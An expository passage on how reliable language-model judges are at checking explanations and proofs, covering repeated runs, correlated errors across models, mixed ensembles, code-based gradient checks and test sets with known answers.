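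Running the judge more times doesn't help with errors that it misses every time. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested two checking methods on research papers with known errors that their authors had later corrected. Even with eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors, and they reported several others per paper that didn't match any known error.

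Mixing very different models adds more independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between models from one company. Between a leading model and a small downloadable one, it was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But small models also make more mistakes, so the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three best models alone reached 93.3%.

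Running code gives the judge evidence that doesn't come from its training text. A judge that only reads an explanation might accept the incorrect rule that evaluates the sigmoid's derivative at the activation instead of the pre-activation, but a gradient check would reveal the error. The check works only if the judge copies the rule into code without silently correcting it. Nobody seems to have measured how much running code helps judges check explanations.

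Anyone who plans to rely on a judge can first test it on the kind of explanations it will check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends testing each combination of writer and judge on cases with known answers. The test set should include natural mistakes by the writer model, because seeded errors may not reveal mistakes that both models tend to make. It should also include explanations that experts have found to be correct, to show how many false alarms a reader would have to deal with.
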